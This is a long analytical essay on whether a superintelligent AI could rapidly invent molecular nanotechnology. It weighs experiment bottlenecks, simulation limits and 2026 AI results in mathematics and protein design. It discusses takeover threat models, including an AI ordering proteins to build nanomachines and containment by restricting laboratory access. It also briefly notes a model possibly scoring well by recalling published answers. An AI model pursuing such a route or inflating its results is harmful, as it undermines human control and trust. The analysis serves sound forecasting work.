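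Yudkowsky's claim is less absurd than this makes it sound. Einstein reached general relativity partly by noticing that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration, which is titotal's point about the spaceship. A brilliant mind might well write down Einstein's theory as one of many candidates. But a long list of candidates is of little use for building anything, and to choose between general relativity and Newton's theory, physicists needed evidence that a webcam pointed at an apple would not record, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

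The story supports titotal. After the first picture, almost all the planet's scientific talent thinks for ten years and is left with two rival theories. The first 128 bits of the second picture, which take about two minutes to arrive, rule one of them out. The characters are also clever people with an enormous amount of time, rather than an example of a qualitative shift in intelligence. They learn much of the aliens' physics by reading about experiments that the aliens have already done.

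As titotal says, an AI that wanted to build nanotechnology would not have to start from an apple, because it could read everything physicists have published. The apple example is useful mainly for showing that better thinking cannot fill some gaps in the evidence.

### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, had made a broader objection in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. One of his targets was a scenario like Yudkowsky's, in which mail-order proteins give an AI nanotechnology within days. Kelly wrote that nobody could find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers. Somebody has to do experiments, and living things take time to respond. Simulations do not avoid this, since people still have to check them against real cells.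 *The Thinkism Fallacy*, another essay on his blog, adds that the most persistent scientists sometimes succeed where the cleverest fail.

Kelly's best example is particle physics. He argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He is nearly right about laws that nobody knows. But the hard part of molecular nanotechnology is working out what known laws imply for a particular arrangement of atoms, and thinking can help with that.

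*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, points out that people have often had everything they needed for an invention except the idea. The Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but as far as anyone knows nobody flew in one until 1783. Glass lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet microscopes came thousands of years later. These examples show that a lack of thought can hold back an invention for centuries, but not that it is holding back nanotechnology, since people have had that idea since the 1980s.

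The reply then lists ways to get around slow experiments, such as making them smaller, running them in parallel and choosing them better. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. As evidence that minds can manage with so little data, it cites a study in which half the people recognised Napoleon from a portrait only six pixels by seven. But they already knew his face, and the few bits that let them pick it out from other familiar faces would not have shown them what a stranger looked like.

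Suppose a reaction fails and there are a million equally likely explanations. A chemist who tests them one at a time will need about half a million experiments on average. A perfect experimenter, who can always find a yes-or-no test that eliminates half of the remaining explanations, will need about 20. No mind can do better with yes-or-no tests, though it could use a test that reveals more, such as a picture of the surface, or rule out some explanations beforehand. Human scientists fall somewhere between these extremes, and nobody knows where for mechanosynthesis. Where 20 experiments would do, better thinking can save half of the experiments if scientists usually need 40, and 99 per cent if they usually need 2,000.

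So a ratio of a thousand to ten is possible, but *Think Twice* gives no example of anyone achieving it. Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science and might ask questions that no human would. The remaining dispute is over how many experiments an AI would need, and *Thinkism* gives no estimate.

### Could a nanomachine work the first time?

Another critic raised this kind of objection to Yudkowsky's scenario of mail-order proteins, arguing that nobody could design a new kind of self-replicating machine without building prototypes and studying how they failed. An experienced engineer can often design a complicated circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have already tested every chip on it. No comparable set of tested parts exists for nanomachines. An AI could not secretly learn what it needed from unrelated experiments, because most of that knowledge would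 be specific to these molecules. The critic concluded that people could probably delay such an invention for years by limiting an AI's access to good laboratories.

Yudkowsky replied that the same style of reasoning would have led people in 2008 to say that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold, and that some people did tell him that. He had considered protein folding the hardest step in his scenario, and had claimed only that a superintelligence could predict it for special proteins chosen because they folded predictably. AlphaFold then predicted it for natural proteins in general.

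This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that something can't be computed. It is a weaker reason to expect nanomachines to work without experiments, because mechanosynthesis has no collection of measured structures comparable to the one AlphaFold learned from. A protein's shape also doesn't fully determine how it will interact with other molecules, and a machine designer needs to know both.

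Yudkowsky's point about special proteins may be more important than the one about AlphaFold. A designer can avoid anything unpredictable, while a scientist who studies nature has to explain whatever is there. Plumbers can rely on a tap without predicting the path of each swirl of water in the pipe. Similarly, an AI would need to find only one set of molecular parts whose behaviour it could predict, out of a vast number of possible sets.

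The head of a nanotechnology company, who opposed Greenblatt in the argument about ten thousand immortal scientists, partly agreed. The company head thought AI could help a great deal with designing large, stiff, slow-moving parts, which would behave enough like ordinary machinery for engineers to use quick, simple calculations. But the available calculations could not reliably predict the reactions that make the parts, and the company head expected years of laboratory work on these whether a human or a machine was in charge. If this is right, better thinking could save many of the experiments on gears and bearings but far fewer of those on making bonds.

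Yudkowsky and Soares still expect the laboratory work to be short. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they describe inventing this technology as "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and say that the testing phase need not be "all that long". They call this their best guess and don't estimate how many months or experiments it would take. Most of their reasons are on the page on experiments, which describes ways to replace slow tests.

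Good experimenters already do several of these things. One is to look for the answer in old data. Einstein's theory of general relativity explained astronomers' much older measurements of Mercury's orbit, so physicists had good grounds to believe it before the eclipse observations of 1919. Another is to run many quick, unreliable tests in place of one slow, reliable one, which works only if the tests' errors are independent. In that case, if each quick test is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority verdict of 11 of them is right about 99 per cent of the time.

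A third option is to skip the test and build something that works whichever theory is right. Early satellite navigation engineers did this by allowing for clocks both with and without Einstein's correction. This is sensible for one or two doubts, but with ten independent yes-or-no doubts, the machine would have to work in 1,024 different situations.

*If Anyone Builds It* also suggests building a faster laboratory. An AI could order a single bacterium designed to make many drugs, and perhaps to take instructions by radio, so that the AI would not have to wait for people to carry out each test. This would help with the protein route to nanotechnology, since those experiments would take place in living cells. It would help much less with the diamond route, where the experiments need a vacuum, in which the bacterium would not survive.

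Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take 15 years. It finished two years early, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods. People who notice a bottleneck can do something about it. But the researchers took over a decade to develop those methods, and the project was only 13 per cent shorter than planned. An AI might have thought of the methods sooner, but it would still have had to build and test the machines.

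### Why not simulate everything?

If an AI could calculate exactly what a group of atoms would do, it would hardly need a laboratory. With some small corrections, the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, describes essentially all of chemistry. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to solve it.

Electrons repel one another, so the behaviour of each depends on where all the others are. An exact description has to assign a number to every possible combination of positions. If a computer divides space into only ten points in each direction, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, two electrons have a million combinations, and *N* electrons have 10^(3*N*). The 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 10^84 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The 200-atom model of a diamond surface that theorists used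 in 2006 has about a thousand electrons, or 10^3000 combinations. Better exact methods need far fewer numbers, but the computation they require also grows exponentially with the size of the molecule, so a faster computer can handle only a few more electrons.

Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, tracks how densely electrons fill each part of space instead of where each one is relative to the others. This needs only one number for each point, however many electrons there are. In principle the theory could still give exact energies, but nobody knows the exact form of the term in its equation for how electrons avoid one another. Different versions of the theory use different guesses for this term.

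Better approximations take more computing time, and the gap widens as the system grows. The time rises with the cube of the number of electrons in the simplest version, and with the fourth power in a more accurate method called GW. The table shows a physicist's rough illustration for a computer with 128 processor cores.

| Electrons in the calculation | Simple version | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
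| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even the more computationally demanding method is not exact. In one test of the band gap, the energy an electron in a solid needs before it can carry a current, the simple version often gave less than half the measured value. The best form of GW was much closer, but still missed by about 8 per cent for diamond, one of the simplest solids.

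Errors of this size matter for mechanosynthesis because the competing bonds are often almost equally strong. In the 2026 experiments with carbon on silicon, the calculated strengths of the two bonds that might break differed by only 0.06 electronvolts. Common versions of density functional theory often get bond energies wrong by 0.1 electronvolts or more, so a simulation could easily predict the wrong break. When heat drives the reaction at room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts changes the predicted ratio of the two outcomes by a factor of about 50.

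But an AI would need to simulate only the individual reactions in this detail, not the whole factory. A factory of 10^15 devices might repeat the same few dozen reactions, and Freitas and Merkle's diamond tools needed only 65 reaction sequences. Once an AI had worked these out accurately, it could treat them as standard steps and model everything larger with much less computation. Getting these small reactions right is the hard part, but it is a far more reasonable goal than solving the Schrödinger equation for a whole machine.

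### What machine learning has changed

So far, machine learning has improved the speed of these calculations more than their accuracy. In May 2025, Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million density functional calculations on groups of up to 350 atoms. Producing it took about six billion hours of processor time, enough for about 60,000 simulations like the 2006 one of carbon on diamond. A model trained on such data can estimate the forces on atoms about 10,000 times faster than the original method. Researchers can use it to follow more atoms for longer, or to try thousands of candidate tools instead of a few.

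This partly answers the objection that mechanosynthesis has no data for an AI to learn from, because a computer can produce the data. However, a model trained on approximate calculations also learns their errors. If the original method predicts the wrong bond, the fast model will too, even though it runs 10,000 times faster.

Microsoft's Skala, also from 2025, aims to improve accuracy. It learns the unknown term in density functional theory from calculations on small molecules that take much more computing time, then applies it in close to the usual time. Its typical error for the energy needed to pull a small molecule apart into atoms is about 0.04 electronvolts, which is less than the difference between the two bonds in the carbon experiment. This is an advance, but small molecules are an easier case than a germanium tool breaking its own bonds against a surface. Finding out whether the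 accuracy carries over requires comparing the predictions with experiments on such tools.

Inexact simulations can also save experiments. Researchers looking for a new material often start with thousands of candidates, use a quick calculation to discard most of them and a more accurate one to discard most of the rest, then make only the few that remain. If each of two calculations correctly discards 90 per cent of the candidates it is given, the laboratory has to test only one in a hundred. This saving is as large as the hypothetical one in *Think Twice*, and ordinary human researchers can achieve it. But it is measured against testing every candidate, which no competent chemist would do even without the calculations.

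### What robots can test

Automation lets a laboratory do more experiments in a given time, and in some kinds of chemistry the numbers are already large. *Think Twice* describes a drug-research machine that runs 1,536 tests at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. These are quick tests of a single kind, in which the robot adds a drop of something and measures the effect.

In 2020, a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool searched for a better catalyst by adjusting the amounts of ten ingredients. Testing every combination of just three amounts of each would have taken 59,049 experiments. Instead, a fairly simple search program with no understanding of chemistry chose which experiments to run, and after 688 of them in eight days the robot had found a mixture six times as active as the one it started with. A fair estimate of how many experiments an AI's intelligence saves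 would therefore compare the AI with a program like this one, rather than with testing every combination.

Making new solids is slower still. In 2023, the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, attempted to make 58 materials in 17 days, and its team reported that it had made 41 of them. Other chemists argued that the software had misinterpreted many of the X-ray measurements and that none of the materials was new. The robots had mixed and heated the powders well enough, but the laboratory could not reliably identify what it had made. Moriarty's group had similar trouble seeing the surface of diamond.

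Even a mind that chose every experiment perfectly would have to repeat some of them many times, because the only direct way to measure how often a step fails is to keep trying it. To be 95 per cent confident that a step fails less than once in *n* attempts, an experimenter needs about 3*n* attempts without a failure. The *Nanosystems* arm would require a failure rate of about one in 3 million, so this test would take almost 9 million attempts. At ten minutes each, they would take one microscope about 165 years, or a thousand microscopes two months.

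A better design can remove most of this work. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions a later design for a similar arm with only 2,596 atoms. If each step added two atoms, an even chance of success would require a failure rate of about one in 1,900 steps, which one microscope could confirm in about 39 days. Nobody has built either arm, and the smaller one may be less useful. But if it works, human designers will have cut the number of tests by more than 99.9 per cent.

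## What has AI's record in mathematics and molecular science shown?

In September 2021, while debating Ngo about how far AI would get before it became dangerous, Yudkowsky wrote that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, but "not so fine" with one designing nanomachinery that factories made of protein could build. He called these "different orders of problem" and thought it was no coincidence that only the nanomachinery could change the fate of the world.

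On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Nobody has built the nanomachinery. So far, events fit what Yudkowsky wrote and Ngo's view equally well. Ngo had just predicted that AI would become superhuman at proving theorems, and at many kinds of scientific research, while it was still far from general. To tell the two views apart, we need to know how Claude and Alpöge found the proof, and whether AI is doing anything comparable in molecular science.

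### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for this number is off by at most about 1.1 million. Mathematicians had long assumed it was true and worked out many of its consequences without being able to prove it.

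They had, however, proved a counterpart of the hypothesis that concerns the number of solutions to an equation in a finite number system, such as the hours on a seven-hour clock. One method, due to Sergei Stepanov, constructs a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, so there can be at most *D* solutions. A polynomial can also have a repeated zero, as (*x* − 3)² does at *x* = 3. If every solution is a zero repeated *m* times, there can be at most *D*/*m* solutions, so a larger *m* gives a tighter limit.

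Mathematicians normally detect this multiplicity by differentiating the polynomial, but a whole number has no obvious derivative. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got around this problem. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, so he steered the project towards a corresponding setting for the full problem. There, a construction called a theta lift could stand in for one unit of multiplicity, and a chain of them could stand in for many. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, which means a million theta lifts in a row for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

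Claude also had much of the technical knowledge. Alpöge admitted he had little mastery of one of the proof's main subjects, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November, so most of the work took about six weeks.

Alpöge still contributed substantially. He chose the problem, recognised which ideas belonged together and found the setting in which they might work. He had been preparing for this problem since he was a student. It is hard to say how far Claude would have got alone or with somebody else.

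### How mathematicians checked it

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof had 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

People could check whether the proof was correct without reading its 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later, describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate programs confirmed that the final theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement, which rules out a valid proof of something subtly different. Several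 independently written checkers then accepted the logic, including two that have been proved unable to accept a false argument.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports the same result from a separate check at the University of Waterloo. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent checkers finished checking the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to the log kept by Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

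Quick and certain checking makes a very long argument possible. Suppose an AI gets each file right 99.9 per cent of the time. Without a way to find its mistakes, its chance of getting all 175,187 files right is about one in 10^76. But if a checker identifies the bad files, the AI has to rewrite only about 175 of them, and perhaps one of those a second time.

No tool can check the design of a molecular machine the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. A simulation may be wrong. An experiment is more reliable but takes far longer, and it may fail for reasons unrelated to the design. Success is also harder to define. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines of Lean, but the specification of a molecular factory would have to cover every part, every reaction and everything that might go wrong.

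### What the proof suggests about other problems

Almost nobody expected the proof so soon. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. As late as July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected it in the 2040s, and a week before it appeared they expected it in about 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many of them do not update their forecasts regularly, but even the more attentive ones were probably off by years. These forecasts concerned a single, exactly stated problem that experts had studied for generations. Forecasts of when AI could design a molecular factory, including pessimistic ones, deserve even less confidence.

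The claim that AI solves only the problems that happen to suit it has also become hard to defend. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the most prestigious in mathematics, and in October it released more than 700 results at once. A sceptic could still say that the famous successes were the problems that turned out to be easy for a machine. Yudkowsky answered in November that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

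Yudkowsky had been "pretty fine" with it in 2021, but that remark was about what the theorem could do. When he later called it a "coal mine canary", he was talking about the methods that found it. He expects those methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". That would include making better AI, since a computer can measure whether a new model scores higher than the last.

Testing an assembler is much harder, so on this view AI might get better at AI research long before it got better at nanotechnology. That would favour the indirect route, in which human-level minds first build a better mind. Williams also takes seriously the opposite possibility, that the ability that proved the Riemann hypothesis will not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. We would then have AI that can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding.

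It is less clear whether Claude produced new concepts, which some sceptics consider beyond present AI. In March, Tao had said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Alpöge's account sounds more like the second, because the proof extends Stepanov's argument with constructions that specialists in another area already knew. But a connection that nobody had made in 167 years is also a considerable discovery.

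Mathematicians cannot yet say much more about the ideas, because they do not understand the proof. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it depends on thirteen assumptions that it does not prove itself. Five days after the first release, a group at Anthropic working with Claude posted a shorter version of the code. It has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, and passed all the same kinds of check. If mathematicians use ideas from the shorter version on other problems, that will be good evidence of new concepts.

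### From predicting proteins to designing them

Yudkowsky's example of a harder problem was nanomachinery that protein factories could build, so AI's work on proteins is the closest test of it. The first large success came in 2020, when AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them. A designer can use a predictor to check whether a proposed chain of amino acids will fold as intended, but somebody still has to propose the chain.

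Generative models now propose new proteins. The best known, RFdiffusion, came from David Baker's group at the University of Washington in 2023. The group trained it by moving the parts of known protein structures at random until the structures were unrecognisable, then teaching a neural network to undo these movements step by step. Starting from a random arrangement of parts beside a target molecule, the network gradually produces the backbone of a new protein that should fit the target. A second network then chooses amino acids that should fold into that shape, and researchers use a structure predictor such as AlphaFold to discard designs that look likely to fail.

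In the original RFdiffusion tests, about 19 per cent of the protein designs bound to their targets. With older methods, researchers often had to test thousands of designs to find a handful that worked.

Drexler thinks this reopens the protein route to nanotechnology. He proposed that route in 1981, but protein design then made what he calls 40 years of "disappointing progress". In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he writes that this obstacle has "melted away". He also warns that a long chain of developments remains, from engineering whole systems of proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck at each stage and AI to set the pace.

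There is good evidence for the first part of this claim. Designers can now make a new protein that binds a chosen molecule after a modest number of attempts. But a machine also has to move in a controlled way and let go at the right moment, and there has been less progress on those abilities. In 2022 Baker's group made a protein ring that fits around a protein axle. The ring could settle in several positions, but heat moved it around at random and nothing drove it in one direction. In 2025 the same group designed enzymes that break a particular kind of chemical bond in several steps, which requires holding reactive groups in the right places as the reaction proceeds. A molecular machine might use parts like these, but they are still far from a machine that makes parts for other machines.

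Drexler's expectation about design is more doubtful. It is reasonable for the middle of the protein route, where nobody has worked out how a soft protein machine would build a stiffer one. But the work on diamond stopped because of an imaging problem that better designs would not have solved. Producing designs faster may just leave more of them waiting for laboratory work.

### A general-purpose model designs proteins

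AlphaFold and RFdiffusion were each built for one purpose, and neither could prove a theorem or plan an experiment. GPT-4b micro, a small model that OpenAI trained on protein data, is similarly specialised. In November 2026 OpenAI tried to design proteins with the GPT-6 family, which also writes programs, solves ARC-AGI-3 games and answers everyday questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the models could design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code.

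The model first proposed how a small protein might attach to one target, IL-7Rα, a protein on immune cells. It then wrote programs to explore shapes and amino acids that would make this possible. Its user could ask for particular features in plain English. A human designer who knew chemistry well could work in much the same way, but more slowly.

The company Onava then made and tested the proteins. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares this with the 19 per cent in the original RFdiffusion paper. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different sets of targets, and the 10.9 per cent is the success rate of GPT-6.2 and the specialised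 models combined.

The choice of target made a large difference. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, shows that 18 of the 35 successes were for a single target, IL-17A, and only one was for TrkA. If Onava tested about the same number of designs for each of the five targets, the success rates ranged from about 28 per cent to less than 2 per cent. For someone building a machine, the low figure matters more than the average, because a machine needs all its parts to work.

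The second experiment had higher success rates, but its task was easier because the model started from something that already worked, whereas in the first experiment it had to invent a shape. The model rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small fragments of antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70 per cent) bound to their target. It also redesigned pieces of five antibody drugs, and 179 of the 272 new versions (66 per cent) could still bind.

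One of OpenAI's computer tests is especially relevant to nanotechnology. The model being tested receives a small group of atoms in a fixed arrangement and must design a protein that holds them there. A protein tool for building other molecules would need to hold its reactive parts in place in the same way. An unreleased OpenAI model succeeded in 43.7 per cent of cases, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion.

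These scores are less reliable than the laboratory results. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, which describes GPT-4b micro, calls computer tests of protein models "often of limited value" because nobody knows whether a better score leads to more useful proteins. GPT-6 may also have achieved some of its scores partly by recalling published answers.

The models were weak at predicting a protein's whole shape from its sequence, which AlphaFold does very well. Binding is only an early requirement, even for a drug, and Onava had not yet shown that the proteins were stable, bound only to their targets, or had a useful effect in the body. GPT-6.2 was no great advance on the specialised tools for designing proteins, but the more important result was that a general-purpose model came fairly close to them.

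### A thousand agents and a pattern in DNA

Anthropic's biology group tried to make a discovery without designing anything. In September 2026 it announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a previously unknown system of enzymes in the genetic code of viruses. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent spotted repeated stretches of DNA "by eye". The repeats resemble CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

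If each agent worked at about the speed of a person, 950 agents working for 21 hours did around 20,000 hours of searching, or ten years of full-time work for one biologist. The agents probably read much faster than a person. A DNA database is also well suited to many searchers, because each can search a different part without waiting for the others.

Whether the discovery was new is disputed. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude. *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (Recul, 2026) also reports the claim that Mestre's doctoral work described the pattern first. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it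 more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without a full record of the search. Mestre's claim matters even if Claude found the pattern independently, because it would mean a small human team had already found it with ordinary resources.

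Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do, and finding out will take experiments. Japanese researchers first noticed the CRISPR repeats in 1987, an experiment in 2007 showed that they help bacteria resist viruses, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. AI could shorten such a process considerably, but most of those 25 years came after somebody had seen the pattern.

### AI at the microscope

A few groups have also used AI to move atoms and molecules with a scanning-probe microscope. In 2020 a program at the Jülich research centre in Germany learned, by trial and error, to peel single molecules off a layer on a silver surface. Each molecule hangs from the microscope's tip by a weak bond that breaks if the tip follows the wrong path, and the program learned paths that kept the molecule attached. In 2022 a group at Aalto University in Finland trained a program to slide silver atoms to chosen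 positions on silver. The 2026 system at Oak Ridge, which manipulates individual molecules, continues this work.

These programs replace a skilled operator at a slow, repetitive task. The Jülich and Aalto programs did not build anything with strong chemical bonds, so their work is closer to IBM's xenon letters than to the carbon experiments of 2026.

Combining the two kinds of work could help with the shortage of data on mechanosynthesis. A microscope making one attempt every ten minutes without stopping would repeat the 197 first placements of the carbon experiment in about a day and a half. It would make more than 50,000 attempts in a year, so four microscopes could match the roughly 170,000 protein structures that AlphaFold learned from in that time. Fifty thousand attempts at the same few reactions would teach an AI much less than the same number of different proteins, so the microscopes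 would have to use many kinds of tools and surfaces. Still, a narrow speedup in the laboratory could supply the examples needed for better design systems.

### Speedup or something more?

Most of these results are narrow speedups, because AI made particular steps faster and people or other programs did the rest.

| Result | What others supplied | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann proof (Claude) | Choice of problem, starting ideas, direction | Speedup of most of the thinking in one subject |
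| Protein design (RFdiffusion) | Goals, amino acids, testing | Narrow speedup |
| Binding proteins (GPT-6.2) | Amino acids, choice of candidates, testing | Narrow speedup, from a general-purpose model |
| Enzyme system (Claude agents) | Possibly guidance; all later experiments | Narrow speedup, mostly from numbers |
| AI-run microscopes | Goals, choice of materials, equipment | Narrow speedup |

Only the Riemann proof has a serious claim to be a qualitative shift. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) thinks it may be mathematics' "Move 37", a reference to a move the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which commentators at first took for a mistake. Yates believes AI has now overtaken people in arguably the most difficult thing human minds do.

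Overtaking people would show a qualitative shift only if a practical amount of human-level thinking would have had almost no chance of achieving the same result. The 167 years of failure do not establish this, because they represent very little thought compared with what a general speedup could provide. Even if a thousand mathematicians had worked on nothing else since 1859, they would have done a total of 167,000 years of work. A million copies of a mathematician, each thinking ten thousand times faster, would do that much in about nine minutes.

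One person may even have been close to a proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft of more than 900 pages without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Masullo says it has problems and is far from ready. If Masullo or anyone else can repair it without using Claude's ideas, that will show the hypothesis was within reach of ordinary human thought. We would learn little from the draft's failure, since most attempts on the problem have failed.

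Claude's most surprising idea, the chain of length √*X*, also made sense to Alpöge once he had seen it. After describing it, he added, "what else could it be?" Go players likewise came to understand Move 37 and learned from it. This suggests that Claude was searching among ideas that people can at least use, but the evidence is weak because people can understand many ideas they would never have had.

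The proof is therefore much better evidence of a very large speedup than of a new kind of thinking. It also comes from mathematics, where a speedup should help most. Mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments, such as growing proteins or cooling surfaces, so faster thinking can shorten almost the whole project.

None of these systems provides a general speedup, which would require human-level ability at every task in a research project. But the gap has narrowed since the time when each success needed its own system. AlphaFold could only predict protein structures, and AlphaGo could only play Go. Claude has now worked on both number theory and viral DNA, and GPT-6.2 can design a protein that binds to its target about one time in nine, with specialised models handling the steps it does less well. Ngo expected AI to spread from theorems into laboratory science in roughly this way. Yudkowsky's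 harder case, in which an AI designs a whole working system of molecular machines, would need many designed parts to work together, and no AI has yet designed even a small system of that kind.

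## Which tests would show that an AI had crossed the threshold?

A small working system of molecular machines would be an obvious milestone, but it would not show that its design required a new kind of intelligence, because human-level minds might have reached the same design given enough years. A test for a qualitative shift must also give some reason to think that human-level minds with the same resources would almost certainly have failed. To serve as a warning, the test must work before the invention exists.

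### Levels of performance and multiples of speed

In his 2014 book, Bostrom lists six tasks at which a superintelligence might excel and so gain power. One is "technology research", which covers designing and modelling advanced technologies, such as nanotechnology, and working out how to develop them. An AI that was good enough at this could by definition produce something like molecular nanotechnology. The definition doesn't depend on how the AI thinks, so a million fast engineers of ordinary quality could qualify. Bostrom gives no score or sample problem that would identify the ability before an AI used it.

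Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set a lower bar in a 2023 essay, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He uses "STEM-level AGI" to mean an AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people do. It need not know every science already, just as a good biologist may know little physics, so failures are hard to interpret. If an AI proves theorems brilliantly but plans poor experiments, it may lack the machinery for experimental science, or it may only lack practice. The bar is also a minimum, so an AI that equalled us and one far beyond us would both pass.

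Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for rating AI systems in *Levels of AGI* (2023). A "competent" AI does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The scale also distinguishes narrow systems from general ones, and AlphaFold already counts as a superhuman narrow system. Percentiles rank performers but don't measure how far apart they are, so a general AI slightly better than the best person at everything would be at the top level, and so would one that surpassed us as far as we surpass chimpanzees. *Levels of AGI* suggests that a general superhuman system might do things people cannot do at all, such as talk to animals, but a system doesn't need such abilities to reach the top level.

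*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, combines quality and speed in its milestones. One is the "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best human research engineer. The company could also run 30 copies of it, each at that speed, for every research engineer it has, using 5 per cent of its computing power. A later milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is the level of the billion experts in Epoch AI's thought experiment. The last milestone is superintelligence, an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

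"Twice as much" depends on the scale. Suppose the median professional makes one unit of progress a year and the best makes ten. If the lead is a difference, it is nine units, and adding it twice to the best professional's ten gives a superintelligence 28 units a year. If the lead is a ratio, it is tenfold, and applying it twice gives 1,000. Both calculations measure the lead in progress per year, which turns it back into a kind of speed. *Superintelligence 5* says there is no obvious way to multiply the quality of an intelligence by a particular factor, and suggests developing measures that separate quality from speed. Other definitions give no number. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls AI superintelligent if it is "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

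METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, popularised another measure in 2025, the "time horizon". This is the length of task, timed on skilled people, at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of eight hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person a working day. The measure is useful for following progress, but it cannot cover tasks that no person can do, because there is no human time to record. Long tasks are also difficult to test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

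### Company thresholds for AI research

The leading AI companies have safety policies that require extra precautions once their models reach certain abilities. Some of these thresholds concern AI research. They don't mention nanotechnology, but they are relevant to the indirect route, in which human-level minds first build a better mind.

Anthropic's threshold is the most precise. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have brought before. For the doubling to count, the company must be able to attribute a substantial part of it to automation and expect the trend to lead to further acceleration.

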